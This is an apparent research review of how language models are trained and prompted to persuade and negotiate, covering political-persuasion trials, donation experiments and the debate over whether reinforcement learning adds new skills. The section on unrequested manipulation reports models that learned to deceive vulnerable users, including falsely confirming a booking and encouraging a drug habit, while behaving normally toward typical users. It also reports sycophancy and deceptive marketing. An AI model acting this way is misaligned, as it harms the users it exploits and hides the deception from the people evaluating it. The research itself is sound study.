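A persuasion task may not produce a price that can serve as the reward, so researchers can instead ask a simulated listener how much it agrees with a claim before and after the argument. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter persuader to increase that agreement. The persuader first lists likely objections, and a small classifier estimates how much the listener currently agrees with each. Reinforcement learning trains the persuader to use these estimates in its arguments.

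The trained model outperformed GPT-4o by about 39% in relative terms, averaged over several listener models and collections of topics. This suggests that it learned more than how to exploit one listener's weaknesses. But all the listeners were language models that lost nothing by saying they agreed, whereas a simulated buyer with a budget has instructions that conflict with the seller's. A reward based on stated agreement can therefore favour arguments that get a model to change its answer, whether or not they would change a person's mind.

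The added classifier also makes the result harder to interpret. Like the planners that researchers attach to unchanged models, it supplies an estimate of the listener's views that the persuader might not have formed by itself.

### Manipulation that nobody requested

The negotiators and persuaders described so far had instructions to influence someone. Training on user approval can teach a model to influence users without being instructed to, because manipulating a user is one way to get a good rating.

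In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chat models on ratings from simulated users in settings such as booking help and therapy-like conversation. Some of the simulated users rated harmful or dishonest replies highly. The models learned to exploit them, for example by telling a user that a failed booking had gone through, or by encouraging a user's drug habit.

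When only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else. This meets part of the definition of strategic influence, since the models chose their replies according to how a particular listener would react. The behaviour is also hard to detect, because tests on typical users would find nothing wrong. Adding safety training or filtering out bad replies with another model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

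The researchers designed the vulnerable users, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such ratings, not how often it would learn this from real ones. A deployed system provided some evidence in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update also included other changes, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

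Learning to flatter everyone requires no planning and is a weaker result than learning to identify exploitable users. Competition for an audience can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained models on the reactions of simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, even though the models were told to stay truthful. The models wrote single messages, so they could learn which claims win approval but not how to prepare for a claim over several turns.

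## Persuasion experiments with people that compare prompting, scale and training

El and Zou's models learned from the reactions of simulated audiences. Trials with people cost much more, and few compare ways of training a model. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest that does. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions.

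One position was that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that they supported the policy, that it was a bad idea (scored in reverse) and that it would have good consequences. Most of the control group chatted with a model about harmless topics such as cats or working from home. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' attitudes afterwards, in points on this scale. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

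### Persuasion by lightly trained models

Ten of the models, seven Qwen1.5 and three Llama 3.1, started from pretrained-only weights. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned each of them to imitate 100,000 general conversations from UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot dialogues. The models had no preference training or reinforcement learning, and the conversations weren't chosen for persuasion. The table compares some of these ten models with models that their developers had trained more extensively.

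| Model | Training after pretraining | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | UltraChat | 1.2 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | UltraChat | 5.4 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | UltraChat | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | UltraChat | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | UltraChat | 8.7 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | Developer's own | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Developer's own | 8.4 |

The largest Llama model was as persuasive as GPT-4o, which the researchers estimate used a similar amount of computation in pretraining. So a model doesn't need reinforcement learning to change people's minds in conversation. This is better evidence about pretraining than most, because the later training was so light. But the experiment didn't test a model with pretraining alone, and imitating chatbot dialogues may have passed on some habits that the chatbot learned from preference training.

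Further training can still help. The two versions of Qwen1.5 72B share the same pretrained weights, but the developer's version moved people 2.4 points further (with a margin of error of about 1.6 points). It may have followed the instructions better or had some more specific skill.

Among the UltraChat models, each tenfold increase in pretraining computation added about 1.8 points. The developers' models showed no reliable trend, probably because their later training differed so much. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which is more than the 3.2 points that Hackenburg and colleagues predict from a hundredfold increase in computation. They attribute the gap to post-training, but OpenAI's methods aren't public, so we can't tell which part of it was responsible.

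### Prompting and imitation

The researchers also tested eight prompts. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved people 8.3 points. One told to focus on facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points, the most of any prompt.

Two of the prompts did worse than the basic instruction, and both resemble the fundraiser's question about children. One, based on a technique called deep canvassing, told the model to ask open-ended questions and listen before presenting any evidence. The other told it to find out the person's moral values and then frame the issue to fit them. Asking first therefore seems to have made the model less persuasive overall.

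That doesn't show that asking questions first is a bad strategy in general. Hackenburg and colleagues began every prompt by telling the model to say hello and then "start persuading", which conflicts with listening first. Questions also use up turns, leaving fewer for persuasion in a seven-turn conversation.

For imitation fine-tuning, the researchers selected conversations that had been unusually persuasive. They predicted each participant's final attitude from the initial attitude, the issue and personal details such as age and party, then kept the quarter of conversations in which the final attitude most exceeded the prediction. They trained the two Llama models, 8B and 405B, to imitate about 9,300 of these. The gain in persuasion was 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance.

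One likely reason is that a conversation can persuade more than predicted because the person was easy to persuade. A commenter in a mailing-list discussion of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* asked whether the training had picked up on people who were ready to change their minds. The statistical adjustment removes only the differences the researchers measured. If luck and persuadability explain most of what remains, the selected conversations are barely better examples than the rest, and a model learns little by imitating them.

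### A reward model that selects replies

The other method left the speaking model unchanged and added a second model to choose among its replies. Hackenburg and colleagues took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment and cut each into fragments containing the first turn, the first two turns, and so on. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict from any fragment how persuasive the whole conversation would be. They also trained it to predict the person's next message and ratings of the conversation, which helped prevent overfitting.

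During a live conversation, the speaking model writes 12 possible replies after each message from the participant (20 in the last experiment). The reward model scores them all, and the participant sees only the winner:

$$a^{*} = \underset{a \in \{a_1, \ldots, a_{12}\}}{\arg\max}\; \hat{Q}(s, a)$$

Here *s* is the conversation so far and Q̂(*s*, *a*) is the predicted effect of the whole conversation if the model sends reply *a*.

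So the method looks beyond the next reply. The paper's main text is easy to misread on this point because it describes the reward model as predicting belief change "at each turn". Participants gave their attitudes only at the start and the end, so the study did not measure belief change for each turn.

However, the method looks ahead only in a limited way. It has learned how conversations usually ended after similar replies, whereas GDP-Zero simulates how the person might answer. In the conversations it learned from, no reward model was choosing the later replies. If most fundraisers who asked about children then ignored the answer, the method would undervalue the question, even though it could follow up with a fitting appeal.

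It also can't choose a reply that the speaking model doesn't generate. A question with a 20% chance of appearing in each reply has a 93% chance of appearing in at least one of 12 independent replies, but if the chance per reply is only 1%, that falls to 11%.

This system resembles reinforcement learning in two ways. The reward model learns from the outcomes of whole conversations, and choosing the reply with the highest predicted outcome is a standard step for improving a policy. But the speaking model's weights never change, and the researchers didn't repeat the cycle by training a new reward model on the improved conversations. The system is closer to CHAI, in which a separate network scores candidate replies, than to the negotiators trained with GRPO. We therefore can't infer from its results how much full multi-turn reinforcement learning would achieve with people.

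Selection added 2.3 points to the two Llama models' average of 7.3. It raised Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

In the University of Oxford press release *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg concludes that very small, widely available models can be fine-tuned to match massive proprietary ones. This holds for the complete system, which included a fine-tuned GPT-4o that judged 12 replies at every turn. The gain came from that judging, while fine-tuning the small model on persuasive dialogues barely helped.

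### Debaters, canvassers and real donations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with expert humans in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers prompted the models to use facts and evidence. They report no training for persuasion, although the developers had trained all the models extensively as assistants.

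The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
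|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coaching led the debaters to make about 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness improved too little to distinguish from chance. In the two experiments that included the debaters, no individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

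The last experiment measured donations to Save the Children. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, Claude raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers raised them by 7 pence. The 95% interval for the difference between Claude and the canvassers is 11 to 18 pence.

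With more than 2,500 people in the two groups, this experiment provides much stronger evidence than Hong and colleagues' donation study, which had 15. It shows that a prompted assistant can be a very effective fundraiser without special training. The experiment didn't include a version trained for persuasion, so it doesn't show whether such training would make the assistant more effective.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite other trials outside politics in which conversations with AI strengthened or weakened belief in conspiracy theories, changed moral views and led people to buy things. The donation trial is the most direct test of the charity example, though £1 is a small stake and the participants hadn't earned it through other work.

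### Persuading without steering the conversation

The models' main advantage seems to have been how much they could write. They averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to reply. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to human speed and limited its messages to about 55 words, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

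Even with the limit on message length, the AI's conversations averaged 6.4 turns, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters. Multiplying turns by words per message suggests that the AI still wrote about a quarter more in total, so per word it was no more persuasive than the best humans in the study. If its advantage had come from choosing better moves, some of it should have survived the limit, since a well-chosen question needs few words. But the models were still told to rely on facts, which works less well in short messages. A prompt designed for brief exchanges might have done better.

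The limit cut the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims in each conversation, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

In the earlier study, Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found that a prompt that produced one more claim per conversation was about 0.3 points more persuasive. Whether the claims were true seemed to matter little. Telling Llama 3.1 405B to use invented information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Prompting the newer GPT-4o to use facts cut the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%.

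However, neither study varied only the number of claims. A prompt or a word limit also changes much else about a conversation, so the figures may overstate the persuasive effect of an extra claim.

A model can supply facts in this way without planning ahead, so a policy that looked only at the next turn could do very well in these trials. At each turn, the model can answer the person's last objection and add several new arguments. It needs broad knowledge and a good sense of what is relevant, but it never has to pass up an effective reply now to prepare for a better one later.

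The number of claims explains less of the reward model's gain. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models. At 0.3 points a claim, that would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the 2.3-point gain. The rest might come from more relevant arguments, a better tone or better preparation for later turns. Training a second reward model to predict only the person's immediate reaction could help test the last possibility. If the version that predicts the final outcome still persuaded people more, looking ahead would be contributing to the gain.

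Facts may also be less useful for getting people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which conversations full of information were less effective at producing real political action. For the donation trial, they gave Claude a narrower instruction, to explain what a donation would achieve.

Participants in that trial rated Claude above the canvassers on every tactic they were asked about. One of the largest gaps was for commitment escalation, which usually means winning agreement to small steps before asking for a larger one. Using this tactic would be steering, but people who had just been persuaded may have rated Claude highly on everything. Only an analysis of the conversations could show whether Claude used it.

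### The value of knowing the listener

Asking a question to prepare for a later appeal is worthwhile only if the answer changes what the speaker should say. The 2025 study provides a rough test of this, because Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models information about the participant in advance. Depending on the experiment, this information included the person's initial attitude and reasons, or details such as age, education and party. They also trained some models to use the information.

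Personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, a gain of about 5%, and no version of it added more than one point. If having these facts at the start makes a model only slightly more persuasive, using a turn to find them out would also help little.

This result may not generalise, for two reasons. The models without the information could still learn about people as they talked, which narrows the gap between them and the models that had it. A model may also use such information badly, and a better strategist would gain more from it. In MindGames, by contrast, o3 did far better when it could see the listener's values than when it had to ask. Political persuasion of this kind depends much less on private facts, so it is a poor test of the skill that MindGames measures.

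Both models persuaded people more in conversation than with a single 200-word message. GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points (41%) further, and GPT-4.5 moved them 3.6 points (52%) further. These gains don't necessarily come from adapting to the person, because a nine-minute conversation also gives the model room for more arguments.

The advantage also doesn't appear in every study. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) reports trials in which interactive chats and personalised messages changed attitudes no more than one generic message did. All the methods moved people by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. Motivational interviewing, which draws out a person's own reasons for change, was often the least effective. Deep canvassing also did poorly in the larger study.

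### How long the effects lasted

The advantage of conversation over a single message also seems to fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after the first experiment, the effect of talking with GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, and the effect of reading its message from 6.1 to 3.0. The 3.0 estimate has a margin of error of 1.5 points, so conversation may have kept a modest advantage, but most of its initial lead had gone.

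In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up participants from the contests with human persuaders, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who reported their attitudes again, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Participants in the donation trial received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

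## Whether training adds a strategic skill or brings out one already present

Liu and colleagues trained a buyer with reinforcement learning, and its share of the surplus in each deal rose from 24% to 84%. This training may have taught the buyer to bargain, or the buyer may already have known how and started doing it more often. The improvement would show that the earlier training had left something out only if the skill was new.

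### Four explanations of a gain

A gain like this has four main explanations. Training may have taught the model a new skill, or brought out one it already had but rarely used. It may have removed a habit of agreeing and conceding that the model acquired when its developer trained it as an assistant. Or the model may have learned to exploit a weakness in its simulated partner.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Comparison that would test it |
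|---|---|---|
| New skill | Before training, the model almost never produces the strategy, even with many attempts and good prompts | Many attempts by the untrained model, with the best available prompts |
| Elicitation | The untrained model sometimes produces the strategy, and a better prompt achieves much of the gain | The same attempts and prompts |
| Removal of an agreeable habit | The pretrained-only version concedes less than the assistant built from it | Both versions in the same negotiations, with the same description of the speaker |
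| Exploitation | The gain shrinks or disappears with a different partner | Partners from other model families, and people |

A single gain can have several of these causes. Removing a habit is a form of elicitation, because the model already had the skill. Exploitation can occur alongside any of the other causes. For example, a model can learn a new trick that works on only one seller.

Liu and colleagues' buyer shows why it is hard to tell whether training adds a skill. Before training, the buyer treated its budget as a target, but an instruction to open low and concede slowly might have corrected much of that. The trained buyer also seems to have bargained well with an unfamiliar seller, unlike one of Tabacof and Joglekar's models. Its improvement is therefore unlikely to come entirely from exploiting the seller it trained against, but it could still have had the skill before training.

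### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers who study mathematical reasoning have a test for this. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reason that if an untrained model solves a problem in any of many attempts, the problem was already within its abilities. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

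$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds in 5% of dialogues therefore has a chance of 1 − 0.95³², or 81%, of succeeding at least once in 32 tries. In practice *p* is unknown, so researchers make *n* attempts, count the *c* successes, and calculate the chance that a random *k* of those attempts would include a success:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Training can improve a model's first attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve at all. In a hypothetical case, training could make a fundraiser much better with three-quarters of donors but useless with the rest.

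| Fundraiser | One attempt | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before: succeeds 5% of the time with every donor | 5% | 81% |
| After: succeeds 50% of the time with three-quarters of donors, never with the others | 37.5% | 75% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. In one experiment, they took Qwen2.5-7B, which had only been pretrained, trained it with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on 821 others.

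| Training steps | Solved per attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The pretrained-only model could solve those 19 and four others. The pattern was similar in programming and visual reasoning. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce.

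The test can also detect when training adds a skill. A model trained to imitate the solutions of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, did better than its starting model no matter how many attempts each was given.

One objection is that a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, especially in 256 attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), a second model checked the reasoning behind each correct answer. It often found bad reasoning from the pretrained-only Qwen2.5-32B, while the trained version's reasoning usually passed even a strict check. Yue and colleagues had checked some solutions by hand and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest school-level problems that their pretrained-only model solved. Lucky guesses therefore probably don't explain their whole result, but the hand check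 covered only a few dozen problems.

### Evidence that training can add something

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) provide the clearest evidence against Yue and colleagues' conclusion in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small transformer from scratch on an artificial puzzle, so they knew everything it had seen. The model has to reduce a string of letters to a single letter within 256 tokens by applying rules, such as replacing "dff" with "b". On harder problems, writing out every step would exceed the token limit, so the model needs shortcuts that combine several steps into one.

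Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. The shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and overtook ordinary steps at about 12,500, so a short training run would have ended before they spread. Abdulsalam and colleagues also cite *ProRL*, a 2025 paper which argues that prolonged training can enable a language model to solve some problems it couldn't solve before.

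They compared GRPO with retraining the model on its own successful solutions, which is similar to the remedy Douglas and colleagues proposed. Retraining improved the model faster at first but then levelled off. It teaches the model to copy everything in a successful solution, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO also uses the failed solutions, so it discourages steps more common in failures than in successes.

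The result also held for Qwen3-4B on the task of simplifying logic circuits. After Abdulsalam and colleagues fine-tuned the model on single steps, it rarely solved circuits that were too long for its token limit, even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts at each. It also used a shortcut that training had never required, and did so correctly in seven of nine circuits.

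But the harder problems in these experiments differ from the easier ones only in length. Given more room, the untrained models might have solved many of them by a slower method, so training gave them a quicker one. That could still matter in conversation, where a fundraiser with only a few turns may have to combine steps that one with more turns would take separately.

### Why the results differ

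Other studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a given set of numbers. After reinforcement learning alone, the model could handle larger sets and solutions with an unfamiliar structure. In *OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each but mostly failed at problems that needed two together. On problems that called for a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

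The difference may depend on whether a model has seen any examples of combining skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models first imitated solutions to two-part problems, then learned to solve problems with three to five parts through reinforcement learning. Without those examples, reinforcement learning did not improve the models, even though they could do each part separately.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) also found that a little outside help made a large difference. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 points. The researchers then added three rounds in which the model first imitated a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of its ability, and the share rose to 9.8 points above that of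 the starting models. Because the teacher supplied part of what the models learned, the gain doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that these studies disagree because their models start in different states. If a model sometimes produces a whole solution, reinforcement learning can make such solutions common. If it can carry out every step but almost never combines them, there may be no successes to reward, so it first needs some examples of the steps combined. A model that can't carry out the steps has to learn them first. Qu tested this account on artificial tasks with only three small models, but it fits most of the evidence and is probably the best summary of the dispute as of late 2026.

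The account also fits the Craigslist buyer that needed imitation before reinforcement learning could improve it. Hua and colleagues report that the share of openings below its target price rose from 3% to 78%. At 3% per conversation, the untrained model had a 62% chance of opening low at least once in 32 tries. Under the sampling test, opening low would therefore count as something the model could already do, but reinforcement learning alone didn't bring it out. One possible reason is that a low opening helps only if the buyer follows it up well, as with the diamond in the card game.

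### Gains from random rewards

If a model already has a skill, even a useless reward might bring it out. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on several kinds of reward, then tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of math problems.

| What training rewarded | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
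| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so Qwen models can't have learned mathematics from it. But Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. On AIME problems from 2025, written after the models' training data ended, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better than random rewards, even for Qwen.

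Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing computer code, although it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it used code and 28.0% of the time when it didn't. Training on uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. In a revised version of the paper, they attribute the increase to clipping, a part of the GRPO training algorithm that limits how much each update can change a token's probability. They argue that clipping reinforces whatever the model already tends to do.

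More frequent use of code can explain only part of the gain. If accuracy with code and accuracy without it had each stayed the same, raising the share of answers that use code from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points. Using code every time would have added about 11.5, roughly half of the 21.4 points that the model gained from random rewards.

Another possible cause is contamination, where the pretraining data included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, cites a test in which models were given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text of 54.6% of the problems, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On new problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the standard chat format lowers the untrained Qwen model's score, so some of the apparent gain may come from learning the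 format.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. It argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are, and that the training data in its experiments don't overlap with the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. The completion test seems to be stronger evidence than a list of sources, which can be incomplete. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as unsettled because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

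Researchers could also use random rewards as a control in negotiation, by shuffling the rewards among the conversations in each group and training a second buyer on them. If that buyer also learned to make lower opening offers, the outcomes of its negotiations couldn't have taught it to do so. The control would be especially useful because Liu, Bergemann and Hua and their colleagues all trained Qwen models, though the effect of random rewards on Qwen's mathematics may not extend to bargaining.

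*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes measuring dormant ability by training models with random rewards. In one experiment, the models trained on meaningless strings of tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with a mathematics instruction. The instruction contained no problem to solve, but it gave the models enough information about the task to draw on what they already knew.

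### Conversations allow only one attempt

The sampling test suits mathematics because a model can try a problem 32 times and a checker can pick out the correct answer. A fundraiser who makes a clumsy appeal to a stranger can't start the conversation over with a better one, because the stranger will remember the first.

Approaching 32 different strangers would not close the gap between the two fundraisers in the earlier example. At a success rate of 5%, the untrained one would get 1.6 donations on average, while the trained one would get 12. Reliability on the first try is therefore part of the skill of influencing people. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@*k* to find the limits of a model's ability, not to judge its practical usefulness.

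Small gains in reliability also compound over a conversation. If a strategy takes five good moves in a row and a model makes each one 80% of the time, it completes the strategy in 0.8⁵, or 33%, of conversations. If training raises the figure for each move to 95%, it completes the strategy in 77% of them. The sampling test would show no new skill, because the untrained model would almost certainly complete the strategy at least once in 32 attempts. But a person talking to the trained model would encounter the completed strategy in most conversations instead of a third of them.

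A system can get some of the benefit of repeated attempts by preparing several replies before it sends one. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model chose among 12 candidate replies, and GDP-Zero simulated whole exchanges. Both methods depend on predicting how the person will react, because the real reaction comes only after the reply is sent.

Success in conversation also depends on the other person. If 5% of donors would give to anyone who asked, a fundraiser with no strategy would have the same 81% chance of getting at least one donation from 32 strangers. To apply the sampling test to dialogue, researchers should look for the strategy as well as the donation. They could count how often an untrained model asks about children and then fits its appeal to the answer, much as one would check the reasoning behind a correct answer in mathematics.

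The mathematics results may not apply to dialogue, because Yue and colleagues tested models that write one answer and receive one score. They suggest that interaction over several turns could give a model new experience to learn from, but they leave this to later work.

### Whether assistant training causes the deficit

Hua and colleagues observe that leading models routinely abandon contested positions after little resistance. They blame instruction tuning and RLHF, arguing that these encourage openness and accommodation, which help in cooperative conversation but not in a negotiation. Bergemann and colleagues instead blame pretraining objectives, which they say reward fluency and agreeableness. That is hard to accept if they mean next-token prediction, since plenty of people in the training text haggle, bluff and refuse. Both groups describe assistants that have had both kinds of training,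 so we can't tell from the failures alone which kind is responsible.

Some evidence supports Hua and colleagues, but it doesn't show that ordinary assistant training makes a model concede more in a negotiation. Shapira and colleagues' pretrained-only models were better at predicting people's moves once a game was under way, but predicting moves isn't bargaining. Later training can make a model more accommodating, as it did with OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o and Sadab and colleagues' holder, but the training in both cases was unusual.

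A pretrained-only model might concede too, because it imitates people who often bargain badly. The imitation model in the CHAI study, which asked for less than a buyer had offered, was a version of GPT-2 with no assistant training. Assistant training can also help. The developer's version of Qwen1.5 72B was more persuasive than the version Hackenburg and colleagues had trained only lightly.

If assistant training causes the deficit, failures by prompted assistants don't show that pretrained models lack strategic skill. The prompted travel agent in Hong and colleagues' experiments was GPT-3.5, which had been through preference training. It may have opened with a long questionnaire because raters like thorough replies, even if its pretrained weights could have supported a better approach. The results would still show that the assistant asked questions poorly, but they wouldn't support the stronger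 claim about what supervised training can teach a model.

A direct test would compare the pretrained-only and instruction-tuned versions of a model in the same negotiations, then give both the same reinforcement learning. If the pretrained-only version bargained about as well before reinforcement learning as the instruction-tuned version did after it, then reinforcement learning would mostly have removed a habit that instruction tuning had added. If both versions started badly and improved by similar amounts, that habit would explain little of the instruction-tuned version's poor start.

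An experiment in mathematics suggests that how much reinforcement learning adds depends on the model it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both the share of school-level problems solved on the first attempt and the share solved within 32 attempts. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning mainly raised the first-attempt share. Yue and colleagues also started from pretrained-only models but found no such gain at 256 attempts, so the result may depend on the model or on the number of attempts. If the result holds for negotiation, studies that start from a model already trained as an assistant will underestimate how much reinforcement learning can add.
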